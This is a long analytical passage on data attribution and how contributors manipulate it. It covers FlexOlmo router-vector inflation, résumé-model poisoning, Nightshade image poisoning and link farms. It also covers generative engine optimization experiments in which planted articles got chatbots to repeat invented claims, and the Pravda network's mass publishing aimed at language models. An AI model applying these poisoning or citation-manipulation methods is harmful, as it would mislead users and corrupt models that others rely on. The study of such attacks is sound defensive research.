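STIM's main protection against cheating is its closed catalogue. It has included only works whose songwriters and publishers it asked individually, starting with recordings from its subsidiary Cora Music, so nobody can upload 10,000 tracks overnight. STIM plans to admit more members, who will need consent from all co-authors and the owner of the recording, according to its *What should I do if I want my music to be included*. These checks would stop people from registering music they don't own, but they wouldn't stop a songwriter from registering new songs that imitate existing ones. The checks will also become harder to carry out as the license grows, which is when cheating would become worthwhile.

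Identity checks help more against impersonation. Some uploaders release AI-generated songs under established artists' names, and Spotify now lets musicians review releases before they appear on the musicians' pages.

Audits could catch some imitations. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, a licensee must report which works influenced the generated music and by how much. If a batch of new tracks suddenly took much of an old song's share, STIM could investigate. STIM couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the new tracks were imitations or just popular influences. Retraining the model without those tracks would show whether they had changed it, but would be expensive. The auditor should be independent of Sureel, especially if Warner owns it.

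Better records of how music was made would help settle who came first. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends recording contributors and edits from the studio onward. It also argues that attribution only has to be fit for purpose, because existing royalty systems rely on samples and proxies. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that influence scores are imprecise, but a less convincing one to gaming, because contributors can exploit predictable errors.

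According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, LANDR and Lemonaide divide the money by how much each contributor added to the training data, rather than by measured influence. Contributors then gain nothing by tailoring their music to an attribution system, but they have more reason to supply music in bulk. STIM combines equal pay for training with influence-based pay for output. This makes each kind of gaming less rewarding than it would be under a single rule, but gives contributors a reason to try both.

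## Data owners who can switch their influence on and off

Songwriters under STIM's license can decide whether a model trains on their work, but not which generated songs their work influences. Attribution-based control, an idea from the nonprofit OpenMined, would let data owners decide both. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* sets two conditions: owners control how much they contribute to each prediction, and users control which sources each prediction relies on. Owners could then shape a model's answers without altering any data, by choosing when to supply it.

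### How attribution-based control would work

At present, a hospital can either give its records to a developer and support every prediction the model will ever make, or refuse and support none. OpenMined's position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, calls this "use bundling" and argues that it leads most owners to refuse. The paper attributes use bundling to two features of current AI, copying and addition. An owner can't control a copy of its data once the developer has it. Training then mixes the effects of all sources in the same weights, which hides what each source contributed, just as a sum of 7 doesn't reveal whether it came from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5.

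The remedy is to mix only what many sources share, such as grammar, and to store each source's particular knowledge separately. Retrieval does this by leaving facts in the owner's database until they're needed to answer a question. Another method divides the model into parts and trains each part on one owner's data. To prevent copying, owners could keep their data on their own servers or in secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware that outsiders can't inspect. Secure multi-party computation would let several owners calculate a joint answer without revealing their data to each other, and differential privacy would add noise to the answers to prevent anyone from reconstructing individual records. OpenMined's Syft software already lets owners set prices and decide who may use their content and what information may leave.

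Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, argue that owners would share far more data if they kept control of it and earned money each time a prediction used it. They compare the 180 zettabytes of data the world has digitized with training sets of at most a few hundred terabytes. But the 180 zettabytes include sensor readings and financial transactions, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much of the data would improve a model. The position paper estimates a smaller gap for text alone, with a year of human writing, including emails and private messages, at roughly 3,500 times the size of the largest training sets. Neither work tests how many owners would take part.

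The position paper also lists three untested assumptions: that a model can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the specific knowledge by source, and combine the parts efficiently.

### FlexOlmo

The best evidence that a model can be divided by data source comes from *FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. Their language model has 37 billion parameters and consists of a public part and seven removable modules. They built it in four steps.

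1. The developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text and gives each data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a module, which starts as a duplicate of part of the public model, and trains it on their own data. Everything inherited from the public model stays fixed, so that modules trained separately will still work together.
3. Each owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that represents what their data is about.
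4. The developer combines the modules. For each token, the model compares the text with all the router vectors and uses the four parts that match best.

The developer can remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's module and router vector. No other part of the model was trained on that data, so the model doesn't need retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

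The table shows average scores on 24 tasks in a smaller version with modules for mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier way of merging separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training on half of the combined data, similar computation | 46.3 |
| Ordinary training on all the combined data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

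With all seven modules, the average over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Shi and colleagues report a 41 percent gain over the public model, but the increase between these two averages is about 24 percent.

The private data was mostly simulated. The "closed" news articles, for example, came from a public web crawl. Owners also have to hand over their trained modules, so whoever runs the model decides which modules are active and could keep using one after its owner objects. The modules can also leak a little data. Given the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents, the model reproduced 0.7 percent of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never trained on them.

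Removable modules make influence much easier to measure. The developer can find a module's leave-one-out value by switching it off and testing the model again. An exact Data Shapley valuation of seven owners would take 128 tests, one for each combination of modules, but no further training.

However, owners train their own router vectors, so they could inflate their influence. A module's score for a piece of text is the product of its router vector and the numbers that represent the text, apart from a small correction. Suppose the public part scores 3 and the news module scores 2. If the news owner doubles every number in their vector, the module's score rises to 4, and its share of the two parts' combined weight in the output rises from 27 to 73 percent. An owner paid by how much the model uses their module would profit from this even if the answers got worse. Nobody appears to have tested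 this attack. The developer could prevent this version of it by scaling all vectors to the same length.

### How owners could exploit the switch

No large AI system uses attribution-based control yet, so nobody has observed owners gaming it. The strategies in this section are deduced from the incentives it would create, though owners already do some similar things.

An owner could let a model use its data only for answers that favor the owner. Suppose a drug company has run ten equally large trials of a drug. Six found an average benefit of 5 points and four found none, so the overall average is 3. If the company lets a chatbot use only the six favorable trials, the chatbot will report a benefit of 5, even though every record it used is real. Companies can already choose which results to publish, but attribution-based control would let them choose again for each question.

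Owners could also hold out for a higher price. In the earlier example, the data from contributors A and B was worth 10 together, and the buyer would lose 8 if A withdrew or 4 if B did. If A demands 8 and B demands 4, they are asking for 12, which is more than the data is worth, and the buyer may walk away. An owner who can switch their data off for a week and then return risks less by holding out, and the buyer notices the loss immediately. Trask and Strahm observe that large technology companies rarely sell the data they collect, which keeps its supply low and its value high.

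Owners with similar data would have to withdraw together to put pressure on a buyer, because losing any one of them barely lowers the model's performance. Suppose a model scores 8 with one owner's data, 12 with two, 14 with three and 15 with all four. The score falls by only 1 point if one owner leaves, but by 15 if all four do. A joint withdrawal is hard to sustain, though, because once three owners have left, the fourth owner's data is worth 8 points to the buyer, which gives that owner a strong reason to stay and sell.

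People have already withdrawn data in groups, although not under attribution-based control. The position paper mentions the Hollywood writers' strike and publishers' restrictions on web crawlers. FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026), the web page of a workshop on collective data strategies, adds the example of academics leaving X en masse for Bluesky. Such withdrawals affect only future training, whereas removing a module would take effect at once.

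Finally, an owner could win users' trust by creating many sources that seem independent. A user may believe a claim if five research institutes support it, without knowing that one company runs all five. This is a false-name attack meant to fake agreement rather than to collect extra payments.

### What small groups can achieve together

The experimental evidence on contributors who coordinate concerns people who alter their data rather than withhold it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider freelancers on a job platform that uses a model to label résumés with skills. A group of them agrees to add a signal, such as an unusual symbol, to their résumés and to pair it with a label they want. If the model learns the connection, anyone who adds the signal will get the label.

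For a model that fits its training data perfectly, they prove that

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Success is the share of résumés that get the chosen label once the symbol is added. α is the group's share of all contributors, and ξ is how common the symbol is in ordinary résumés. Δ is how much less likely the chosen label is than the most likely one on résumés with the symbol, and is at most 1. The group only has to outweigh the other data that contains the symbol, so a tiny group can succeed if the symbol is rare. When Δ is 1, the bound gives the following group sizes for a 90 percent success rate.

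| Ordinary résumés with the symbol | Group size that is enough |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |

Hardt and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, DistilBERT, on 25,000 real résumés to recognize ten IT skills. The group inserted a rarely used dash after every twentieth word as its signal. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it needed fewer than 125 altered résumés to consistently control the model's answers.

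Contributors usually can't choose their own labels, so in a second test the group could add the dash only to résumés that already had the desired label. It then needed about 10 percent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole data set, depending on the skill. This was enough to get the skill onto the model's list for a résumé, but not to reliably make it the first choice. Both strategies worked better when the platform trained its model for longer.

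The groups in these tests were simulated, and real ones have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the group's benefit S. Joining is then worthwhile only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group's success rate must already exceed 40 percent to attract new members. In the résumé example, outsiders who hear about the dash can use it without having contributed anything, so γ is close to 1 and almost nobody has a selfish reason to join. The group could keep the dash secret, but that would make recruiting difficult.

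*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) later had two groups plant competing signals in the same kind of résumé model. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that when members follow the plan imperfectly, mistakes in the labels do the most damage. Organizers may therefore do better with a small, disciplined group than with a large, careless one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) found that when several groups act at once, their success depends on their sizes and on how closely their goals align. The résumé experiments used models that choose from a fixed set of labels, so they are only weak evidence about what a group could make a chatbot say.

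### Artists and Nightshade

Artists who post their work online cannot switch off its influence on AI models, because developers can ignore a request not to collect it. Some artists use Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago that makes images harmful to train on. For example, it changes a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but a model that trains on it learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

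Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered images could control what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. With 50 images, they could usually make it draw a cow when asked for a car. A small number was enough because the altered images compete mainly with other images of the same subject, much as the freelancers compete only with other résumés that contain their symbol. Even in a collection of 600 million images, more than 92 percent of the subjects appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions each. The damage also spread to related subjects, and after attacks on 250 prompts the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

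Shan and colleagues want to make unlicensed training so risky that developers respect artists' refusals. Unlike covert poisoning, this deterrent works only if developers know about the threat. Many artists liked the idea, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that by June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, had more than 8.8 million downloads combined.

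These figures show that many contributors will alter their data to gain control over its use, but not that they have succeeded. There appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. Developers can also defend themselves. *LightShed* detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images in tests and can remove the changes. Artists still get what they wanted if a developer discards the detected images, but not if the developer cleans the images and trains on them.

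### Traceable sources and missing data

The main defense of attribution-based control is that it makes manipulation traceable. If a chatbot gives a false answer and lists the sources behind it, a user can find the source of the error, switch it off and ask again. The position paper suggests signatures to confirm who supplied the data, and cryptographic proofs that the data is unaltered or passed peer review. This would improve on current language models, where attribution often can't identify the source of a fact and removing a source's influence may require retraining.

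Traceability has limits even against false data. The position paper acknowledges that users would have to rely on large amounts of information they can't see. A signature on a false record proves only who signed it, which helps little if the signer is one of five institutes with the same hidden owner.

Selective supply is a more serious problem because it can bias an answer without any false data to trace. In the drug example, the chatbot would correctly list six real trials as its sources, but the list would not reveal the other four.

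One argument for this control is that the company might otherwise share no trials at all. Six real trials may be better than none if users know that four are missing. But users who assume they are seeing all the evidence could be more misled than if the chatbot had said it didn't know.

The system could therefore record refusals as well as uses, and tell the user that the company supplied six of its ten trials. It could also require owners to set rules in advance for whole data sets, so that they couldn't pick records to suit each question. Both measures would reduce the control that is supposed to persuade owners to share, and the company could still avoid them by never registering the four unfavorable trials.

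## From link farms to web pages written for chatbots

Most of the manipulation described so far took place in proofs and experiments. Web search has a much longer record of real contributors manipulating a measure of influence, because a page's rank largely determines how many people see it. Businesses that once only wanted to rank higher in Google's results now also want chatbots to recommend them, and they use some of the same methods.

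### PageRank and link farms

Google's original ranking measure, PageRank, scores a page by the links that point to it. Imagine someone who browses the web at random. At each step they follow a random link on the current page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jump to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of their time they spend on it:

PR(p) = c × Σ PR(q) / links(q) + (1 − c) / N

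The sum runs over the pages q that link to p, links(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. A link therefore counts for more if it comes from an important page with few other links.

The last term gives every page a small score of its own, even if nobody links to it. Someone who can create pages cheaply can collect these small scores by pointing many "boosting" pages at one target page. Such a group of pages is a link farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links only back to the boosting pages. Any links the spammer can get from other sites also point to the target. With k boosting pages, the target's score is

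PR(target) = 1 / (1 − c²) × [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1) / N]

where λ is the score that reaches the farm through links from other sites. At c = 0.85, the first factor is about 3.6, so the farm multiplies the score coming in from outside by 3.6. This happens because 72 percent (c²) of the target's score flows out to the boosting pages and back again, then 72 percent of that returns, and so on. A single boosting page is enough to create this loop.

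Each additional boosting page also raises the target's score directly, by about 0.46 on a scale where the average page scores 1. A farm with 100 boosting pages and no outside links gives its target a score of 46, compared with 0.15 for a page that nobody links to. The second hundred pages add as much as the first, whereas under Data Shapley each extra copy of the same data adds less value than the one before.

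Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If the owners of two 100-page farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages, each target's score rises from 46 to 86, because the boosting pages no longer absorb any of it. In larger alliances, the members' interests can conflict. When Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina modeled ten farms of different sizes, linking every target to every other raised all ten scores, but linking them in a ring lowered the score of the largest farm, whose owner would do better to leave or to charge the others a fee to stay.

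### TrustRank, Panda and Penguin

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) builds on the observation that good pages rarely link to spam. TrustRank is PageRank except that the random jump always lands on one of a small set of sites that people have checked, so trust spreads outwards from those sites and weakens with each link.

The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. To find starting points whose links led to much of the web, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers took the top 25,000, dropped those that no major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178 run by a clearly identifiable organization. In a sample they also checked by hand, nearly 20 percent of the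 sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups contained almost none. But TrustRank could not separate good sites from spam among those with few incoming links.

Under TrustRank, boosting pages have no score of their own, so the part of the formula that grows with k disappears, and a farm with a million pages is no more effective than a farm with one. However, the loop still multiplies any trust from outside by 3.6, so the spammer's best strategy is to get links from reputable sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards, or they can build a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam.

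Search engines can also detect farms by comparing the two kinds of score. Suppose the target of a 100-page farm has links from reputable sites that would add 1 to its score without the farm. Its PageRank is about 50, but only 3.6 remains if random jumps never land on the farm, so 93 percent of the score comes from the farm's own pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95 percent of the 25,000 sites they flagged this way were targets of large farms. They expected spammers to respond by making their farms less regular, even though this would slightly lower their rank. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up study, notes that no single method detects every kind of spam.

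Some site owners manipulated the content of their pages instead of the links. Content farms such as eHow published articles to match popular searches (Los Angeles Times, *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011)). In February 2011, Google began to demote sites that copied others or offered readers little. The update, later known as Panda, noticeably changed the results of 11.8 percent of searches, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). When Google extended it to other languages that August, it typically affected 6 to 9 percent of searches (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011)). Site owners complained that pages with stolen text outranked the originals after the update, and Google asked the public for examples to help it detect copies, according to *Google Panda*, an archived encyclopedia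 article.

Google's Penguin update followed in April 2012 and demoted sites that used manipulative links. Companies could then sabotage a competitor by buying spam links to its site. Later that year Google released a tool that let site owners disown such links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount bad links rather than demote the whole site. The penalty for similar data in data markets has the same flaw, since a spiteful seller can use it to reduce a competitor's pay.

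### How generative engine optimization works

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI systems cite it or repeat its claims. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. They rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently AI-generated answers used each page. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40 percent. Repeating keywords, an old tactic for ranking higher in search results, helped little or not at all.

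This result applies to pages that the system has already retrieved, and getting retrieved may be the harder part. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search engines turn each question into several new searches that differ every time. The engines rank pages by how well each page's meaning matches these searches, and they cite mostly from the top of the ranking. This ranking differs from Google's and Bing's and changes from week to week, so a page that Google ranks first may never reach the chatbot.

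*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the industry was claiming more than the evidence supported. It pointed out that being retrieved, being cited, having one's claims repeated and receiving visitors are different outcomes. An agency can report more citations even if the answers never repeat its client's claims.

Publishers can still experiment without access to a model or its gradients because they can see its answers, as any user can. A citation tracker repeatedly asks several chatbots the same questions and records which brands they name and which pages they cite. The publisher changes a page, waits, and checks the numbers again. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13 GEO providers, most of which offered such monitoring. The English-language services cost between $29 and $2,500 a month.

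However, this feedback is noisy. If a chatbot names a brand in 30 percent of its answers, a publisher needs about 350 answers before a change and another 350 after it to reliably detect a rise to 40 percent. Even then, an update to the search engine might have caused the rise.

Trackers also show where to publish. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten chatbots with web search and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most cited sites received 71 percent of the citations on Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, but 21 percent on DeepSeek. Some chatbots cited their owners' sites unusually often. ByteDance sites received 26 percent of the citations from ByteDance's Doubao, which cited them 13.5 times as often as other chatbots did. Many of the most cited sites let anyone publish. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening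 an account and posting.

### The invented-concept experiment

Liu and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary user could get content into the chatbots' answers. They wrote articles on three topics: a made-up technical concept, a made-up product, and an opinion about the technology industry that people already debated. Each article contained invented names or numbers so that they could recognize its claims in an answer. They posted the articles on nine platforms that the chatbots often cited, and questioned all ten chatbots every day for a week.

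Eight chatbots cited the invented concept, but only three cited each of the other topics. The last two columns of the table cover only the chatbots that cited the topic, starting from the day each first cited it.

| Topic | Chatbots that cited it | Answers that cited it | Answers that repeated its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
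| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Competition is one likely reason for the difference. Nobody else had written about the concept, so a chatbot that searched for it could find only the researchers' articles, whereas many other sources covered the existing debate. This doesn't explain why the invented product did so poorly, since nobody else had written about that either, but questions about which product to buy may lead a chatbot to pages about real competing products. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

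The product's result was also unusually weak for an invented topic. When the researchers made up ten more topics, including products, foods and places, and published three posts about each, nine of them reached at least one chatbot. Six of the ten topics reached five or fewer of the ten chatbots, and the most successful reached eight.

Controlling the answers about something that doesn't exist can do harm if people are led to ask about it. A company could make up a name for a treatment and advertise it, and people who then asked a chatbot about it would get an answer based on the company's own pages. State propagandists can exploit topics with little reliable coverage in a similar way.

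The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons, the researchers placed one article on a platform that chatbots often cited and a similar one on a platform they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in answers sooner. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. On Sohu, a popular Chinese platform, a topic with one post received 24 citations and a topic with 20 posts received 128. That is about five times as many citations for 20 times as many posts, but each number of posts was tested on only one topic, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Link farms gave a better return, because a page's PageRank rises in proportion to the number of pages boosting it.

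The researchers also paid a commercial vendor $14 for the service. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts about an imaginary medical imaging technique on five platforms. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it is weak evidence of what $14 would achieve for a product with many competitors.

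### A network of paid articles

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about ordinary products. The researchers paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. They then searched for other clients of the accounts that posted the articles, and for other accounts that promoted those clients. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms, analyzed 1,985 of them, and classified 466,357 articles from those accounts as paid promotion. This count is an estimate because software did most of the classifying. A person who checked 153 of the articles agreed with the software's classification for 89 percent of them.

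The network mostly sells ordinary goods and services, such as skin cream and exam preparation. Its accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on the video platform Bilibili, but that doesn't matter if chatbots find the articles. Rankings such as "top ten anti-wrinkle creams" grew from 16 percent of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, as Chinese chatbots began to search the web.

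Tang and colleagues asked nine chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, shopping questions. Of the pages the chatbots cited, 4.5 percent came from accounts known to belong to the network. The share rises to 7.2 percent when copies on other sites are included, and to 20 percent when every page that mentioned the client is counted, though some of those pages are genuine coverage.

It is much less clear that the articles changed the answers. In a larger set of questions, the chatbots named the client in 52 percent of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68 percent. They almost always named the client for exam preparation but rarely for cat food. Clients that published more were not named more often. In the smaller set, chatbots named the client in 59 percent of the answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15 percent of the others, but some clients are well known enough to appear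 in both the cited pages and the answers anyway.

Individual claims are easier to trace. The network published 1,185 articles that named one client, a bicycle brand. Many called it the "king" in a supposed traditional hierarchy of one king and four queens. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When Tang and colleagues asked chatbots whether another client, a stock-advice company, was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized it, despite the network's articles defending it.

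Using many accounts to promote one client is a false-name attack. The extra accounts make the client's claim look like the opinion of many independent writers and give a chatbot more chances to retrieve it.

Companies have also tried this on Reddit, which Liu and colleagues found to be the most cited site on both Google's AI search and the chatbot Grok. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators of a biohacking forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because, they said, companies selling these products were covertly posting to influence chatbots. This is the moderators' account, and it doesn't establish how often the posts changed a chatbot's answer. But false advice about an unapproved drug could do much more harm than undeserved praise for a bicycle.

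### Content farms that want human readers

Many sites full of AI-written articles aim instead to earn money as eHow did, by showing advertisements to visitors. They gain nothing when a chatbot cites them without sending visitors.

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes one such business, Brown Brothers Media. It buys established publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting, and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month to attract readers through Google and other platforms. In 2025 the company said its sites had more than 50 million page views a month. It deleted large amounts of content after the reporters began asking questions. The purchases resemble the search for trusted links under TrustRank, because the company buys a reputation that somebody else built.

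*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites data from the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify showing that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-made pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page normally sends an ad request when a browser loads it, so these numbers reflect visits by people or bots rather than citations by chatbots. Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to competition over what chatbots recommend, but the figures would look the same if all the sites were aimed only at human readers.

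The two businesses may fare differently as chatbots replace visits to websites. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) reports that Google Search sent publishers 34 percent less traffic than a year earlier, and that over two years small publishers lost 60 percent of their visitors from search, compared with 22 percent for large ones. Farms that depend on advertising lose income when traffic falls, as honest publishers do, but GEO vendors don't, because their clients pay for the articles whether or not anyone clicks on them. Advertisers could cut off the ad-funded farms by refusing to appear on their pages, but this would not affect GEO vendors.

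The same site can earn advertising revenue and influence chatbots' answers. A chatbot may retrieve an article that a site owner wrote only to sell advertising, and an owner with 50 million page views could also sell mentions to brands that want to appear in those answers.

### Countermeasures

Platforms have so far relied mostly on moderation and on detecting AI-written text. The biohacking forum banned whole subjects, which also stops honest discussion of them. In July the newsletter platform Substack announced a partnership with Pangram, which makes software that detects AI-written text. Such software can find mass-produced articles, but it cannot show whether someone paid for them, and a vendor can avoid detection by hiring people to write.

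*GEO-Flag* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting pages that someone has optimized for AI search. Detection is difficult because the features this optimization adds, such as clear headings, statistics and references, are also features of good writing.

Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts. The network's accounts used near-identical titles, promoted the same client in the same weeks, and often copied articles from one platform to another within an hour. Chatbots could treat all the pages from such a network as one source. This resembles paying clusters of similar data in a data market, and it could hurt honest people in the same way. For example, several reviewers might praise a new bicycle in the week it goes on sale.

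The vendors have already adapted their articles. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights program in China showed a GEO service that had made major chatbots recommend a fictitious product within days, and regulators began a campaign against the practice. Rankings had made up 50 percent of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December but fell to 18 percent by September, while titles in the form of a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until early September, then suddenly switched to other formats, including articles that warned readers about misleading rankings and then presented the brand's "real" standing. The switch coincided with a bulletin from the regulator, but Tang and colleagues could not establish that the bulletin caused it. The number of accounts posting promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast.

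Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbots should limit their reliance on any single site and give less weight to very new posts on open platforms. Nobody has tested these measures against GEO vendors. Giving less weight to new posts could also lead chatbots to overlook important news, since the first reports of a product recall may appear in such posts.

### From search to training data

As with search engines, an AI developer that trusts a site because of its general reputation also trusts everyone who can post there. In 2004, Gyöngyi and colleagues had to exclude 22 hosts of personal web pages from their test because they could not classify any of them as simply good or bad. Reddit and Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, can't be classified that way either. Developers could judge the account instead of the site, but a training set that keeps only the text of each page lacks the follower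 counts and posting times that exposed the Chinese network.

Feedback is much slower for someone trying to influence a model through its training. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, chatbots took from an hour to more than five days to start citing new posts, so a vendor can try dozens of versions in a season. Someone who wants to influence a model's weights has to wait for the developer to train and release a new model, and usually can't find out whether their page was in the training set. They could question the model with web search turned off, as *What Drives AI Citations?* did to measure what models already knew. But even if the answer changed in their favor, they would not know whether their page was the reason.

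This makes careful trial and error difficult, which helps developers. It does less to stop people who publish in bulk and don't need to know which page worked. GEO vendors may also affect training without trying to, because their articles stay online and crawlers can collect them for later models.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in training. Google could revise Panda several times and re-rank the same pages each time. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, citations fell, although Doubao still cited the invented concept four days later. Deleting a page does not change a model that has already trained on it, so developers have to reject manipulated pages before training, when they cannot yet see how those pages would affect the model's answers.

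## The Pravda network and state content aimed at AI systems

A government that wants chatbots to repeat its account of a war can use the same methods as a GEO vendor, and it can keep publishing for years without a paying client. Russia is the best-documented case. Since 2023, the operators of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, have published more than 15 million articles, and many researchers think they publish for machines rather than people. These researchers call it LLM grooming: mass publication intended to make language models repeat a narrative. Chatbots cite Russian state sources, sometimes often, but there is much less evidence that the Pravda network is the reason.

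### Fifteen million copied articles

The network, whose name is Russian for "truth", consists of sites that copy all their content in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea.

*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a company that has tracked the network for years, had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages by October 28, 2026. The English site is the largest, with 2.4 million articles.

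Part of the increase from CheckFirst's previous total of 7 million consists of older articles that CheckFirst had missed, so the network did not double its output. It published 6.8 million articles in 2025, or about 18,600 a day, and was still publishing about 18,000 a day in the month before the count. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, with no obvious effect on the volume.

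Older estimates of the network's size may be too high. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives a widely repeated figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone. CheckFirst's numbers imply only about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024, perhaps because CheckFirst removed likely duplicates.

### What the operators intend

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, introduced the idea of LLM grooming in February 2025. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes 108 new domains and subdomains full of largely identical, automated pages. The nonprofit infers that the operators set up the network to flood language models. Pages like these have little to attract human readers, which makes the inference reasonable but doesn't prove it.

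*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), adds technical evidence. The network's English site has a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of its articles so that a crawler can collect them quickly without following links from page to page. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the operators want to shape language models' answers. The sitemap shows that the operators want crawlers to visit, but it doesn't show that they have AI developers' crawlers in mind, because newspapers also publish sitemaps to help search engines find their articles.

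John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads Russian propaganda from Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI," according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. His remark shows that he hoped to influence AI systems, but not that the Pravda network was planned for that purpose.

The best evidence of a plan concerns a different organization, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files leaked from the agency. A planning document for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and sets monthly targets that include editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train"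 six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia describes a copy of Wikipedia that would accuse a leading politician of made-up crimes. The agency wanted to host the copy in Turkey to hide the Russian connection.

Most of the files have no agency logo, but European officials and researchers believe they are genuine. Baker and Bengani, who reported the story for Bloomberg, used historical domain records to confirm that the 42 websites in the agency's screenshots existed. They found three sites with Wikipedia-style pages about Armenia. The hosting provider suspended those sites two days after the country's June election.

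The files therefore show that a Kremlin contractor intended to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. An outside firm cannot adjust the weights of six AI platforms a month, so "train" presumably meant publishing pages for chatbots to find.

The agency also has a reason to make its work look effective, because officials approve its funding. It counted 86 million views for a false story about Ukraine's president buying apartments in Dubai, including ten million from 19 of its own "project contractors". A propaganda contractor, like a data seller paid by influence score, can find it easier to raise the measure than to achieve what the client wants.

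### Why two audits found 33 percent and 5 percent

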